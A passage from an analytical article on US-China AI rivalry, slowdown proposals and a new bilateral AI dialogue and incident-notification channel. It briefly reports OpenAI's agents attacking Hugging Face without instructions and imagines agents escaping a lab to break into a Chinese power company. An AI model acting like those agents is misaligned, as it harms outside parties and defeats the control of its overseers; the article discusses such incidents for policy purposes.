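American officials also rejected the slowdown, citing competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, Qi reports, and Trump said the country had to beat China. The panellists in Hong Kong reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Gao cited development, and Gong cited evidence and markets. In the published accounts, neither claimed that China had to build AGI first or would suffer permanently if it came second.

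They may have kept such thoughts to themselves in front of an international audience. Gao had been willing to use the language of great-power competition at home, in the *People's Daily*. But in Hong Kong he said that cooperation would speed up AI progress and that conflict would hurt both sides. Someone who thought the first country to build AGI would dominate forever would have little reason to want the other side to go faster too.

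A refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence of an existential race. A company that is catching up would refuse, as would an official who wants AI to raise productivity or a scientist who thinks testing can manage the danger. Their response to a burdensome limit that applied equally to both countries would be stronger evidence. Gong's mandatory reports and Gao's restrictions are small steps toward such a limit, but Amodei's proposal did not offer one, because it was designed to leave America ahead.

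A Chinese laboratory's motive for working at full speed may make little difference to an American executive. Qi cites a Reuters report that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. A laboratory that keeps going for purely commercial reasons poses that dilemma just as much as one that wants to dominate the world, so the United States could keep racing even if Chinese companies do not think they are in a race.

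### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

The Hong Kong panellists were more hopeful about talks between the American and Chinese governments. Officials from both countries held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It says the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, mainly because they relied on diplomats and security staff whose institutions had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

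Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, but the US issued no matching statement at first. Later that month, Concordia AI described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic".

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September. Amodei applauded the incident hotline in his November essay.

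A hotline could be useful even if the two countries never agree on how fast to develop AI. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A call explaining what had happened could prevent retaliation and help the company shut the agents out.

Gong told the forum that the two sides should first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been reportable under a rule covering any system that attacks outside targets without instructions, but not under one limited to physical harm or serious economic damage, since nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. The first rule would give earlier warnings, but each government would also learn much more often about failures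 at the other country's companies.

Asia Society thinks bureaucracy may be the greater obstacle in the near term. In both countries, the people who can test a frontier model are usually not the people with the authority to act on the results. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot license models or stop their release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, and no body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years.

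It recommends starting with narrow measures on risks both governments already recognise. Biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. Self-improvement and loss of control, which worried both Amodei and the Hong Kong panel, would enter the talks only in the most optimistic case.

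Axios reported in September that the next exchange was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who might have led it, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post's account in The Free Press Journal. In early December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Officials may have met privately or at a lower level, but Gong was still asking the two sides to put the channel into practice.
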